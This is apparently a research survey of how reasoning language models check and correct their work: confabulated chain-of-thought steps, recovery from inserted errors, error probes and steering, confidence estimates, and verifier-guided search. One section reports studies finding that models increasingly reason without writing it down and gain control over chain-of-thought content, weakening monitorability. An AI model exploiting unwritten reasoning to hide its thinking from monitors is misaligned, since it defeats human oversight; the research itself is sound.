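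Li and colleagues count a step as confabulated if the internal measure and the written chain disagree and the probability of the answer changes by less than 2 percentage points. They cite as support the finding that the committed answer never changed during such steps, but this follows almost automatically from the definition. The definition also does not require the model to have committed early, since a step qualifies if the chain has already stated the answer and the internal measure has not registered it. By the researchers' own criterion for early commitment, 85 percent of confabulated steps came from chains where the model had not committed early.

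Their interventions are more convincing because they measure the final answer's accuracy. Replacing the text of confabulated steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at a confabulated step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. Models do seem to write some steps that their answers don't need, but the 58 percent figure is a poor estimate of how many. The chain as a whole did improve accuracy. In the five models that also answered without a chain of thought, accuracy averaged 27 percent without one and 69 percent with one.

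### When a model copies the stated answer

Some of these experiments give a model finished working and ask for the answer, which the model may simply copy from the working. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested this on school word problems whose worked solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Putting errors into the last third of the solution lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia deleted the answer line but kept the reasoning, errors there lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

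Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong answer line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100 percent of cases. The rate was 30 percent for Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, and about 1 percent for Qwen 2.5-32B.

This makes the results on decorative steps harder to interpret. If a chain has already stated the answer, a small model can copy it, and altering the check that follows will then have no effect. A late step may also get a high score just because it contains the answer, and Zhao and colleagues found higher average scores in later steps. Copying is a less likely explanation for the largest models in their study, because it was rare at 32 billion parameters.

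In the tests Garcia ran while models were writing, fewer than 5 percent of final answers were determined early in the chain. That result also makes it harder to believe that models usually have their answer before they write the reasoning, though it doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who used different problems and a different measure.

### Recovery from inserted errors

Models often do change their line of reasoning when a researcher inserts the error. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine reasoning models, inserted text at a chosen point, deleted everything after that point and let the model continue. They inserted wrong steps, false mathematical facts, random characters, paragraphs from Wikipedia and the beginnings of reasoning about unrelated topics. After a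 false claim about multiplying by 9, for example, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem.

Most models still reached the right answer nearly every time. The researchers sampled eight continuations of each altered chain and counted a problem as solved if at least five were right. When they intervened 30 percent of the way through the chain, QwQ-32B solved 99 percent of the problems, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters solved 94 percent, and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion solved 65 percent. Some of the failures would probably have happened anyway, since a model that has solved a problem once may fail on a second try.

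The choice of problems probably explains most of the difference between these rates and the 4 to 6 percent chance that a model replaces a wrong candidate answer with a right one. The insertion experiment used only problems that every model had already solved. In the study by Kang and colleagues, the wrong answers came from the models themselves, often on problems that were too hard for them. *Self-Correction Bench* found a similar contrast between planted errors and errors that small models had made themselves.

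Expressions of doubt may help models recover. In undisturbed chains, about 15 percent of sentences expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. This share rose sharply after most insertions and returned to normal within about five sentences. When another model paraphrased the chain so far without changing its content, only about 8 percent of the following sentences expressed doubt, and accuracy fell more consistently than after any other intervention. But the paraphrase also changed the style of the whole chain, so something other than the drop in doubt could have lowered accuracy.

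Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step raised the share of logic problems solved by less than one percentage point. Adding it after the start of unrelated reasoning raised the share by 7 to 21 points, perhaps because the model might otherwise have continued on the wrong topic.

Recovery also depends on how hard the task is for the model, as Jia and Mu (2026) found in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They changed a number in one step of a correct solution and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B carried the error through to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time on school word problems and 64.5 percent of the time on harder multi-step arithmetic. The size of the error hardly affected either rate.

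Carrying an error through hurts accuracy, but it shows that the model was using its written steps. On the easy problems, the model could apparently reach the answer without them, so decorative steps may be most common on problems that a model finds easy. The shares that Zhao and colleagues report for the largest models come from problems that strong models nearly always solve, and the shares might be lower on harder problems.

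Jia and Mu's automatic labels are less reliable for some tasks than for others. On their hardest set of reasoning problems, human annotators found that the model had carried the error through in 24 percent of a random sample, while the automatic labels gave 44 percent. The labeling mistakes involved answers given as words or letters, so they shouldn't affect the arithmetic result. It is also unclear how often a model that reached the right answer had noticed the error, because a judging model classed between 4 and 89 percent of these continuations as silently ignoring it, depending on the judge's instructions.

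DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model of similar size, carried at most 17 percent of the inserted errors through to its answer on any of the three main problem sets. But Jia and Mu altered steps in the reply, which the model writes after its long chain of thought, so it may already have worked out the answer by then.

### Reflection as training material

Passages that seldom correct an answer can still be useful in training. Kang and colleagues took correct chains from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They made six training sets by cutting each chain after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to its sixth, then trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Every set contained 28 million tokens, so the one with the longest chains covered about half as many problems as the one with the shortest.

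Models trained on the longest chains scored 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain. Later checking accounted for only 0.3 points, even though the models learned to write about 5,600 more tokens per response after their first answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that longer chains expose a model to several ways of solving each problem.

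Examples of successful correction didn't teach the models to correct themselves. The researchers varied the share of training chains in which a right answer replaced a wrong one, from none to all, but the trained models became no more likely to fix a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on two other models. It raised first-answer accuracy by 4.6 and 7.7 points but added at most 0.3 points through later checking.

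### When to stop checking

Researchers call this kind of wasted reasoning overthinking. Models don't reliably check more when problems are harder. Kang and colleagues found more reflection after the first answer on easier problems, and in the study by Long and colleagues, the easiest of four problem sets had the highest share of reflective steps. Unfamiliar text can trigger checking even when it is correct. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a correct step written by another model, most models' reasoning grew by less than 15 percent, but Phi-4-reasoning-plus's became about five times as long. Inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened every model's reasoning by more than half.

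Extra checking can also spoil answers, especially when the model is usually right. Li and colleagues added the line "Wait, let me verify each step" to finished chains of reasoning and let the models continue. On a set of logical-deduction problems, Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy rose from 27.5 to 77.5 percent. On another set of logic problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 87.5 to 65 percent. Each test used only 40 problems, but the pattern makes sense, because a model that is usually right has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix.

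A stopping rule has to predict when further checking won't help. Kang and colleagues trained a small model to detect candidate answers as Qwen3-8B wrote them. Their simplest rule ended the reasoning at the first candidate. An adaptive rule used a second small model to predict, from the question alone, whether a later correction was likely. If it was, the reasoning continued until the third candidate. The table gives the percentage of problems solved and the tokens saved by the adaptive rule.

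| Problem set | No early stop | Stop at first answer | Adaptive stop | Tokens saved by adaptive stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 97.4 | 94.4 | 96.0 | 37.6 |
| AMC | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.4 | 34.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 82.1 | 77.9 | 79.6 | 21.6 |
| Olympiad Bench | 80.2 | 76.9 | 78.4 | 19.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8 | 65.0 | 65.8 | 21.7 |
| Average | 84.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 24.5 |

On average, the adaptive rule saved 24.5 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. When the model stopped at its first answer, it got 19.1 percent of problems wrong, compared with 15.3 percent when it continued, so the later text removed about a fifth of the errors. On MATH-500, the easiest set, stopping at the first answer more than doubled the error rate, from 2.6 to 5.6 percent. Some of the added errors may come from the detector, which could mistake an intermediate result for an answer and stop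 the model too soon. With a more cautious setting, the adaptive rule saved 12 percent of tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

Long and colleagues skip individual checks and let the reasoning continue. They first collected past checks by the same model and had GPT-5 label whether each had found an error. When the model begins a new check, their system retrieves similar past checks. If those almost never found an error, the system inserts a short instruction to move on. It doesn't interfere with changes of strategy. This saved up to 20.3 percent of tokens with about the same accuracy. That seems a better trade-off than stopping at the first answer, though the two methods have not been compared on the same models and problems.

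Developers can also train a model to write shorter chains of reasoning. Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from 300 of Nemotron3-Nano-30B's own chains and trained the model on what was left. On mathematics problems, its average chain shrank from 732 to 488 tokens, a reduction of about a third, and its accuracy stayed at 88 percent. The paper reports the reduction as 66 percent, which is roughly the share of tokens that remained.

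## What happens inside a model when it detects an error?

A reasoning model's written checks are only part of its computation. For every token, the model also computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that never appear in the text. The model's layers, usually a few dozen, each adjust the activations they receive and pass them on to the next. Researchers can record the activations and look for a pattern that accompanies mistakes.

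### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. To build one for errors, researchers collect many solutions, label each as right or wrong, and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They then fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$p(\text{error}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

comes out high for wrong solutions and low for right ones. Here $w \cdot h$ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about errors, but the model may not use that information.

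Steering can test whether a pattern affects what the model does. Researchers choose a direction $v$, which is a fixed list of numbers, and add it to the activations while the model writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push, and a negative value pushes the opposite way. If the output changes as predicted, the direction can influence the behaviour. A strong push can also produce behaviour the model would never show on its own.

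### A check traced to three attention heads

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used both methods in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* to study Countdown, a game like the Game of 24 but with a different target each time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the game by reinforcement learning, after which the model wrote every chain of thought in the same format. Given the numbers 20, 14 and 40 and the target 28, it tried one combination after another, writing "(not 28)" after each failure and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 ÷ 20.

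This regularity let the researchers read the activations just before each verdict. At most layers, a probe could distinguish successful attempts from failed ones more than 90 percent of the time. Adding the probe's directions to the activations could make the model write that a failed attempt had worked, or that a successful one had failed.

The researchers then looked for the components that carry out the check. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model reached a right answer, 33 of its 576 heads directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. Turning off these 33 heads made the model reject nearly all its right answers and keep trying other combinations. Turning off only three of them, all in the same layer, had almost the same effect. Turning off these three also made units in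 later layers almost inactive, including those that make the model more likely to produce words such as "success".

These heads are necessary for the check, but Lee and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole mechanism. Turning off other small sets of heads could also disable the check. The 33 heads also mattered in Qwen2.5-3B before its Countdown training, but the three mattered less, so training may have concentrated an ability the model already had. The results were weaker in a general reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. With 351 of its 1,920 heads turned off, it usually rejected a right answer at first and then corrected itself, writing for example "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

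Countdown answers are unusually easy to check because the question contains the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers. A miscalculation that happened to give the target would presumably pass. Checking a proof or a historical date takes knowledge that the question doesn't supply. Lee and colleagues only speculate that similar activations are involved in those checks.

### A probe that predicts wrong answers

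In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) had nine models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each attempt 100 ordinary mathematics problems. They trained probes on the models' activations at the end of the working to predict whether the answer was wrong.

The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. On 200 new problems, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.95. Yet when the model rated its own confidence out of 5, it gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55, close to the 4.87 it gave its right ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but still express confidence.

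The 0.95 is the best of the paper's five results on new problems. The other four models scored between 0.72 and 0.85, and a separate test of Qwen2.5-3B on 89 problems gave 0.80.

A probe can also score well by recognising hard problems, on which the model is more likely to fail. This may explain why a probe that saw only the first step of the working scored 0.79, even though the written errors came later. To control for difficulty, the researchers compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In Qwen2.5-3B, wrong attempts had an average error score of 0.48 and right ones 0.28. In Qwen2.5-14B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.50 and 0.45. In the only model trained for long reasoning, right attempts tended to have higher error scores, though that could be chance.

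Yuan and colleagues then tried four ways of using the signal to repair errors:

- Steering away from the error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave Qwen2.5-3B 62 percent accuracy. A random choice gave 56 percent and a majority vote 75 percent.
- Asking for a revision whenever the probe flagged an answer didn't help. Even when the answer key decided which answers to revise, accuracy rose by only one point.
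- Copying activations from a right attempt into a wrong one damaged the output. An equal mixture of the two took Qwen2.5-3B from 65 percent to zero.

The probe's poor result in choosing among 12 attempts supports the suspicion that it responds to how hard a problem is, which doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same problem. At least one of the 12 attempts was right on 88 percent of the problems, so a probe that reliably recognised right solutions would have done much better.

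The paper concludes that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", meaning that it indicates an error but can't correct it. The copying experiment is weak evidence for this, because activations taken from one text may not fit another even if the signal is causal. In one exception, subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent on problems that the models sometimes solved. But the gain may amount to two problems, because all of that model's reported scores in the test match whole numbers of correct answers out of 15.

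### Silent recovery from an inserted error

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted an arithmetic error at the start of a model's chain of thought and let the model continue. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The inserted error was 3 + 4 = 6. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model ended its chain of thought with $20, but in its reply to the user, it calculated 3 + 4 = 7 and gave the right answer, $18.

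On school word problems, three DeepSeek models left an error in their chain of thought but corrected it in the final reply in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected it within the chain in fewer than 6 percent. Qwen3-4B corrected the error in the chain in 43 percent of cases and only in the reply in 20 percent. Phan and colleagues call recovery in the reply "hidden" self-correction and attribute it to an internal ability to detect errors.

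The models might have just solved the problem again. The researchers tested this by hiding the question while the model wrote its reply, so that it had only the faulty chain to work from. The largest DeepSeek model still recovered 67 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when it could see the question. But recovery is weak evidence that a model noticed the mistake, because the faulty chain contained the numbers 3 and 4, and a model that adds them again will get 7 either way.

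The same models rarely recovered from their own errors. When an unaltered reasoning chain ended in a wrong answer to a word problem, the reply corrected it in 5 to 11 percent of cases. The earlier behavioural tests found a similar gap in recovery between inserted errors and a model's own.

Phan and colleagues computed a steering direction by taking the average activations in replies that recovered from a faulty chain and subtracting the average in replies that followed a correct one. The direction pushed the models towards words such as "Wait", "Nope" and "wrongly". Adding it to the models' activations made them better at finding the wrong step in other people's solutions, by about 5 percentage points on one benchmark, and subtracting it made them worse. Steering with the model's internal representation of the word "wrong" had no consistent effect.

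Steering raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77 to nearly 90 percent on word problems with an inserted error. On four sets of ordinary problems, the effects ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 6.6. The larger gains are doubtful. Several came from competition sets of 30 problems, where one problem is worth 3.3 points. Another was a rise from 57.7 to 62.9 percent for Qwen3-4B on word problems, but elsewhere the paper reports that the model solved 96 percent of those problems without steering.

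### Why steering worked in one study and failed in the other

The two studies steered along different directions and mostly tested different errors, which may explain why their results appear to conflict. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove a direction that predicts failure, but removing a sign of failure doesn't necessarily supply the missing reasoning. Phan and colleagues strengthened a direction they found to accompany recalculation, which should help when the model can do the calculation correctly.

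The inserted errors were simple slips in problems that the models usually solved, whereas the models in the study by Yuan and colleagues failed on problems they found hard. On ordinary problems, both studies found mostly small effects. Steering seems able to make a model recheck its work more often, but there is little evidence that it helps a model correct errors it would otherwise miss.

### What models learn about their own accuracy

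Developers might do better to train a model to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to do this. The models answered multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic without a chain of thought. Before answering each question, they estimated their chance of being right.

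Before training, the models' stated estimates barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match). After training, a probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.73 on topics left out of the training. Part of the improvement may come from using a probe instead of stated estimates.

The researchers then asked what the estimates were based on. One possibility was consistency, meaning how strongly the model favours a single option. They defined it as

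$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives 97 percent to one wrong option and 1 percent to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88, but its chance of being right is only 1 percent.

The estimates matched accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training data, and consistency more closely on less familiar ones. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on some kinds of arithmetic and tested on another, its estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When the same model was trained on medical questions instead, its estimates for new medical topics had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. These estimates were far too high on many questions where the model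 reliably chose the same wrong option.

Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned which kinds of question they usually get right, as an outside observer could, and also learned to detect how settled their answer was. Only the second ability carried over to new subjects, and it can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently. Human confidence may have a similar basis. All ten models were fairly small, and the results may not apply to answers that follow a long chain of thought.

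### Doubt supplied from outside

A model could still use its confidence to catch errors as it writes, if that confidence fell when it made a mistake. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (2026) asked four models without long-reasoning training to state two percentages after every step of a mathematics solution, one for their confidence in that step and one for their confidence in everything so far. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in 2,017 faulty solutions.

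At the first wrong step, the models' stated confidence in the step averaged between 95 and 99.9 percent. Their stated confidence in the solution so far fell by at least 10 points at 8.7 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's errors and at no more than 1.6 percent of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence was close to chance at distinguishing correct work from incorrect work, with an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.56.

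Theron then cut solutions off after the first wrong step, replaced both percentages with either 95 or 10, and let the model continue. Theron did the same after correct steps, using problems that each model solved on some attempts but not others. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer.

| Model | Wrong step, marked 95% | Wrong step, marked 10% | Correct step, marked 95% | Correct step, marked 10% |
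|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 |

All four models corrected more errors when the inserted percentages indicated doubt, but they also abandoned more correct work. For Llama, doubt added 10.2 points after wrong steps and subtracted 13.0 points after correct ones. An outside monitor that inserted doubt would therefore help Llama only if more than 56 percent of the steps it flagged were wrong (13.0 ÷ [10.2 + 13.0]). The threshold was 36 percent for Qwen, 45 percent for Phi-4 and 67 percent for Mistral.

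Theron concludes that detecting the error is the main obstacle to self-correction. Repairing it is also a large obstacle, since the models reached the right answer at most 43 percent of the time even when Theron inserted a sentence naming the wrong step. Theron didn't examine the models' activations, so the models may have had some internal sign of the error that their stated percentages didn't reflect.

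### Reasoning that models don't write down

In the Countdown study, the probe could read the verdict before the model wrote it. More capable models may do much more of their reasoning this way. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI studied how well models reason without a chain of thought. They found that this ability improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

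$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \ln p(w_t \mid w_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $p(w_t \mid w_{<t})$ is the probability the model gave to each actual token $w_t$ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Developers try to lower perplexity in the first stage of training, so ordinary progress in that stage also seems to strengthen the reasoning that models do without writing it out.

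Some changes to a model's design have the same effect. A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs its activations through the same layers more than once, so it does more computation before it writes each token.

Wang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. They call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models improve. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also reports, based on its tests, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*,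 2026).

The OpenAI study concerns reasoning in general, which includes checking a sum or comparing a result with a target. A strong model may therefore check an answer without writing anything about it, so counts of written checks may miss a growing share of models' checking.

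## How does a verifier steer the search for an answer?

Probes and steering act on a single attempt at a question. A system can also make several attempts and use a verifier to choose among the finished answers or to decide which unfinished solutions the generator continues.

### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method has no verifier. In a majority vote, also known as self-consistency, the system samples N solutions, groups them by final answer and returns the answer with the largest group. Best-of-N ignores the groups and returns the answer of the solution that the verifier scores highest. A verifier-weighted vote combines the two by adding up the scores within each group:

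$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the final answer of solution $i$ and $r_i$ is its score. If every score were 1, this would be a majority vote.

Suppose five samples give the answers 12, 15, 15, 15 and 9, with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Answer | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 15 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

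Best-of-N returns 12, while the majority vote and the weighted vote both return 15. If 12 is right, the verifier has found a rare correct solution that voting would discard, but if it is wrong, voting has kept one bad score from deciding the answer.

Voting over many samples works when the right answer comes up more often than any single wrong one. If a model is right 40 percent of the time and its mistakes are scattered, the right answer will usually win. But if it gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and one particular wrong answer 30 percent of the time, more samples make the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

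*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on 32 solutions per question from a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. The verifier had only 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two years of the AIME mathematics competition, a mixed set of mathematics problems (LiveBench) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

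| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Best-of-N | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |

Best-of-N did worse than a plain vote on all three mathematics sets. Its accuracy soon levelled off and sometimes fell as N grew. A larger sample is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier overrates. The weighted vote beat the plain vote on every set, but only slightly. Each AIME set has 30 problems, so a gain of 2.2 points is less than one problem.

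Montgomery and colleagues also tried a rule called pessimistic verification, which averages the scores in each group and subtracts a penalty that is larger for small groups:

$$\bar{r}_a - \alpha \frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the average score of the solutions that give answer $a$, and $n_a$ is the number of those solutions. In the example above, with the researchers' setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule gives 12 a value of 0.50 and 15 a value of 0.20, so it returns 12. The rule performed about as well as the weighted vote, although a single high score can outweigh a majority more easily than in the weighted vote.

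### Training a verifier to judge whole answers

An outcome verifier learns from solutions that developers have already marked right or wrong. Montgomery and colleagues sampled one solution to each training problem from each of ten models and marked the final answers automatically. They discarded problems that all ten models had solved or all had failed, since these give no contrast to learn from. They then took a small language model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single score. For each pair of a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, training reduces

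$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that converts a probe's total into a number between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the right solution scores well above the wrong one. The finished verifier reads a solution in one pass and writes nothing, which makes it very cheap.

A generative verifier writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, trained theirs in four steps:

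1. The generator writes several solutions to each training problem.
2. A stronger model, GPT-4o, reads each one beside a reference solution and writes a critique that ends in "Yes" or "No".
3. The developers keep the critiques whose verdict matches the answer key, with equal numbers of each verdict.
4. They train the verifier to produce these critiques without the reference solution.

The verifier writes a critique of a solution, and its score is the probability it then gives to "Yes". A system can sample several critiques of the same solution and average their scores. A model that wasn't trained as a verifier needed up to 16 times as much computation to reach the same accuracy.

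### Scoring unfinished work

The system needs a process verifier to intervene before a solution is complete. Training one requires data about individual steps, and *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes three sources of it. Human experts can mark each step, another model can mark it, or developers can let a model continue from the step many times and count how often it succeeds.

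The third method estimates the value of a partial solution, meaning the expected success of its continuations:

$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi}\big[R(x, y, z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is the solution so far, and $z$ is a continuation written by the model $\pi$. The reward $R$ is 1 if the completed solution is right and 0 if it isn't. If 5 of 20 continuations succeed, the estimated value is 0.25.

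A step's value differs from its correctness. In the Game of 24 puzzle, the opening 4 + 8 = 12 is correct arithmetic, but its value is zero because it leads to a dead end. A step that contains a mistake can still have a high value if the model usually corrects the mistake later. The value also depends on which model continues from that step.

Sampling continuations from every step of a long chain of thought takes a lot of compute, and the boundaries between steps are often unclear. Wang and colleagues avoided both problems. For each of about 45,000 mathematics problems, they collected 14 chains of thought from DeepSeek models of four sizes and cut each chain at four random places. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, finished the solution from each cut. The researchers labelled each result right, wrong or unfinished, and dropped the problems that the small model never solved. This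 left 2.5 million labelled examples. They trained a value model of the same size to predict the label at every token of the continuation, so each outcome provided thousands of training points.

### Beam search and tree search

Early checks can save a lot of work. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a monkey that types at random and a perfect verifier. With 26 keys, the monkey needs 26³ = 17,576 attempts on average to type three particular letters if the verifier checks only complete attempts. If the verifier checks every letter and the monkey keeps the right ones, it needs about 78 keystrokes. A real verifier makes mistakes, so an early check can also discard a good beginning.

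Beam search applies the idea to reasoning. With a budget of four solutions, of which the system keeps two at a time, it works like this:

1. The generator writes four openings.
2. The verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best two.
3. The generator continues each of the two in two different ways, which makes four again.
4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 until the solutions are complete, then chooses among them by best-of-N or a weighted vote.

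The partial solutions form a tree with the question at its root, and each continuation is a branch. In the breadth-first search that Wang and colleagues describe, the system keeps only the best branch at each stage, so every later candidate shares the same beginning. Diverse verifier tree search guards against a bad beginning by dividing the budget among several separate beam searches and pooling their final answers.

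Wang and colleagues combined this kind of tree search with their value model and chose the final answer by weighted vote. They tested it on 120 problems from two years each of AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition for high-school students. A generator with 1.5 billion parameters solved 19.4 percent of the problems in one attempt. With a budget of 256 solutions, it solved 39.7 percent by majority vote, 43.2 percent by weighted vote and 45.7 percent by value-guided search. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the last figure as 64, but its detailed results give 256.) The verifier therefore added 6 percentage points to the majority-vote result, 3.5 from weighting finished answers and 2.5 from guiding the search.

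The search itself seems to need good guidance. Choosing branches at random but keeping the same final vote lowered accuracy at every budget. Replacing that vote with best-of-N removed the benefit of the search.

The gains were less consistent with stronger generators. With a 7-billion-parameter generator and 128 solutions, search scored 56.4 percent and a majority vote 50.5 percent. With a 14-billion-parameter generator and 64 solutions, search scored 61.0 percent and the vote 59.6 percent, but on AIME 2025 search did worse than the vote, at 59.6 percent against 67.0 percent. The value model was trained only on completions by the smallest model, which may be a poor guide to what a stronger model can finish. Wang and colleagues expect that stronger generators will need value models trained on reasoning like their own.

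### How often to call the verifier

The value-guided search worked best when it checked the solution every 4,096 tokens. Its solutions averaged about 11,200 tokens, so the verifier intervened only two or three times in each. Chen and colleagues studied this choice directly with a method called Variable Granularity Search, in which a number $g$ sets how many steps pass between checks:

1. The verifier scores the current candidates, and the system keeps the best $B_1$.
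2. The generator extends each of these by $g - 1$ steps without any check.
3. It then writes $B_2$ alternative next steps for each, and the system returns to step 1.

The search is ordinary beam search when $g = 1$ and best-of-N when $g$ equals the length of a whole solution. For a solution of $L$ steps, the generator writes $B_1(g - 1 + B_2)L/g$ steps and the verifier makes $B_1 B_2 L/g$ judgements. If a solution takes 12 steps and both $B_1$ and $B_2$ are 4, checking after every step requires 192 generated steps and 192 judgements, while checking after every third step requires 96 generated steps and 64 judgements.

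Strong generators did better with fewer checks. On a standard set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about 88 percent with $g = 3$, using a quarter of the computation it needed to reach 87.5 percent with $g = 1$. A weaker general-purpose model, Llama-3.2-3B, did best when the verifier checked every step. But on the harder AIME problems, less frequent checking tended to work better for all the generators once the budget was large enough. Chen and colleagues suggest that hard problems may need broader exploration, or that the verifier's step scores are less reliable on them.

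Many of the frequent checks were redundant. Over half the time, a verifier's score changed by less than 1 percent of its range across two steps. With a large budget, using a larger verifier less often worked better than using a small one at every step. A version of the method that adapts $g$ to the task and budget improved accuracy by up to 3.1 percent over beam search and 3.6 percent over best-of-N, and cut computation by more than 52 percent.

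A system can also vary the number of checks within one problem. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (Qu, 2026), simple rules first discard next steps that break an explicit constraint, such as those that use an undefined symbol. A learned score ranks the rest, and a compute-intensive verifier checks only the top few. If none passes, the system tries again or goes back to an earlier step. This method beat best-of-N, majority voting and beam search on competition mathematics with 44 percent fewer verifier calls. The number of checks at each point depends on how widely the scores are spread, which Qu uses as a sign of uncertainty. This measure is doubtful because scores also spread widely when one step is clearly better than the rest.

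### Getting more out of each check

A verifier that gives whole-number scores often can't separate two candidates. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, a model asked for such scores gave both candidates the same one in 27 percent of comparisons. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probabilities behind the score instead. Suppose a model gives one solution a 60 percent chance of a 4 and a 40 percent chance of a 5, and another solution 90 and 10 percent. The likeliest score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 4.1. The full formula also averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations:

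$$R = \frac{1}{CK} \sum_{c,\,k} \Big( \sum_{s} s \cdot p_{ck}(s) \Big)$$

The verifier applies each of $C$ criteria $K$ times, and $p_{ck}(s)$ is the probability it assigns to score $s$ the $k$-th time it applies criterion $c$.

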